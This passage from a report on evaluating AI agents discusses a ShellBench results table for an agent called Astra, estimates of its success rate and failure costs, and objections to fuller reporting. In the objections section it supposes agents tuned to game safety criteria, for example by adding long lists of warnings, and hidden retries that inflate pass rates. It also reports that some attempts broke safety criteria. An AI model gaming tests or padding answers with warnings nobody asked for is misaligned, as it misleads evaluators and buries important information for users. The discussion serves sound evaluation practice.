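| Three successes in three (pass^3) | 48.8% (37.7% to 54.7% by harness) |
| Successes and attempts for every task | — |
| **Checker** | |
| Who or what graded | GPT-6.1 Sol for 90 tasks, code tests for 10 |
| Agreement with people, single criteria | 89.9% of 278 decisions, all models |
| Agreement with people, whole tasks | — |
| **Time and cost** | |
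| Median time per attempt | — (1.31 to 2.86 minutes by harness, models pooled) |
| Time within which 99% of attempts finish | — |
| Cost per attempt | $1.10, estimated ($0.60 to $1.94 by harness) |
| Cost per success | $1.76, calculated from the figures above |
| Time a person needs to check a result | — |
| **Failures** | |
| Attempts that broke a safety criterion | 9.4% |
| The same, among otherwise correct attempts | 6.5% |
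| Failures by severity | — |
| Failures that nobody can undo | — |
| Success rate by stated confidence | — |

ShellBench discloses more than most of the sources in the previous table, but eleven rows of the form still have no figure for Astra. The team could fill some of these rows by calculating from data it already has, such as by counting the successes for each task. Others would need new work, such as timing people as they check results.

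Readers can estimate one of the missing figures, the uncertainty in Astra's success rate. Astra both succeeded and failed in about 26% of its sets of three attempts, so the variance of its success rate between errands is at most about 0.147. Over 100 errands, that gives a standard error of up to 3.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 70% for its success rate on similar errands.

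The empty severity row is a bigger problem for a buyer deciding whether to use Astra. Suppose a finished errand is worth $50. At a 62.5% pass rate and $1.10 per attempt, using Astra unattended is worthwhile only if the average failure costs less than about $80. If a $10 review of each attempt catches 90% of failures, that limit rises to about $540. A dinner note without its file names costs almost nothing to fix, while a duplicate freight payment could cost thousands. Without severity grades for the failures, the buyer can't tell whether the average is above or below $80.

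The form also doesn't show how Astra would do on a company's own work. ShellBench covers personal errands, so a company that wants to process insurance claims would need to run its own test. It could report the results on the same form, with one harness and one effort level in place of the averages.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Repeated runs are expensive on some tests. All 4,500 of Astra's attempts on ShellBench cost about $5,000 at the estimated prices, which a developer could easily afford. But one official attempt at each of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős cost about $20,000, so 19 more at each would cost about $380,000. An evaluator could instead choose 20 of the problems at random and make four more attempts at each, for about $24,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether using cheaper versions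 of a test is good practice. An evaluator can fill in many rows of the form, such as versions, limits and token costs, without extra runs.

Companies may also object that fuller reports would reveal commercial secrets. Meta gave Koc and colleagues access to Muse Wonder Full before it had a public price, and their paper leaves out the model's identifier. Evaluators also keep test tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on tasks that became public. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their private prompts from that model because Anthropic required all users to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

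Most of the form avoids this conflict. A table showing, for example, that an agent succeeded in two of three attempts at task 17 lets readers calculate pass^k without revealing anything about the task or the model's design. Full records of attempts are harder to share because they may contain the test material or show how a harness works. An outside auditor could examine these records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts.

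A third worry is that developers will train their models to do well on whatever the form contains. They could raise a safety score without making an agent safer. For example, an agent that added a long list of warnings to every answer might pass more of the ShellBench safety criteria that penalise omissions. Users would have more to read and might miss an important warning.

Reporting several figures from the same attempts makes some kinds of gaming harder, because the figures must be consistent. For example, hidden retries that improve a developer's pass rate also raise its reported cost and time per attempt, provided the developer is honest about those. Tests on unseen tasks are a stronger defence. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, argues that governments need their own tests because models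 become too closely fitted to widely shared ones. CAISSI is the new name of the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2.

The last objection is that most readers won't study a form with more than twenty rows. A single overall score would be easier to read, but its weights, like those in the reliability score that Rabanser and colleagues calculated, might suit nobody's job. A better solution is to keep the full form and put the figures most relevant to the intended use at the top. For an agent that will pay invoices unattended, those are the number of severe failures, the number of attempts and pass^k. Someone who will check every draft an agent writes can start with the pass rate, the cost per success and the time each draft takes to check.
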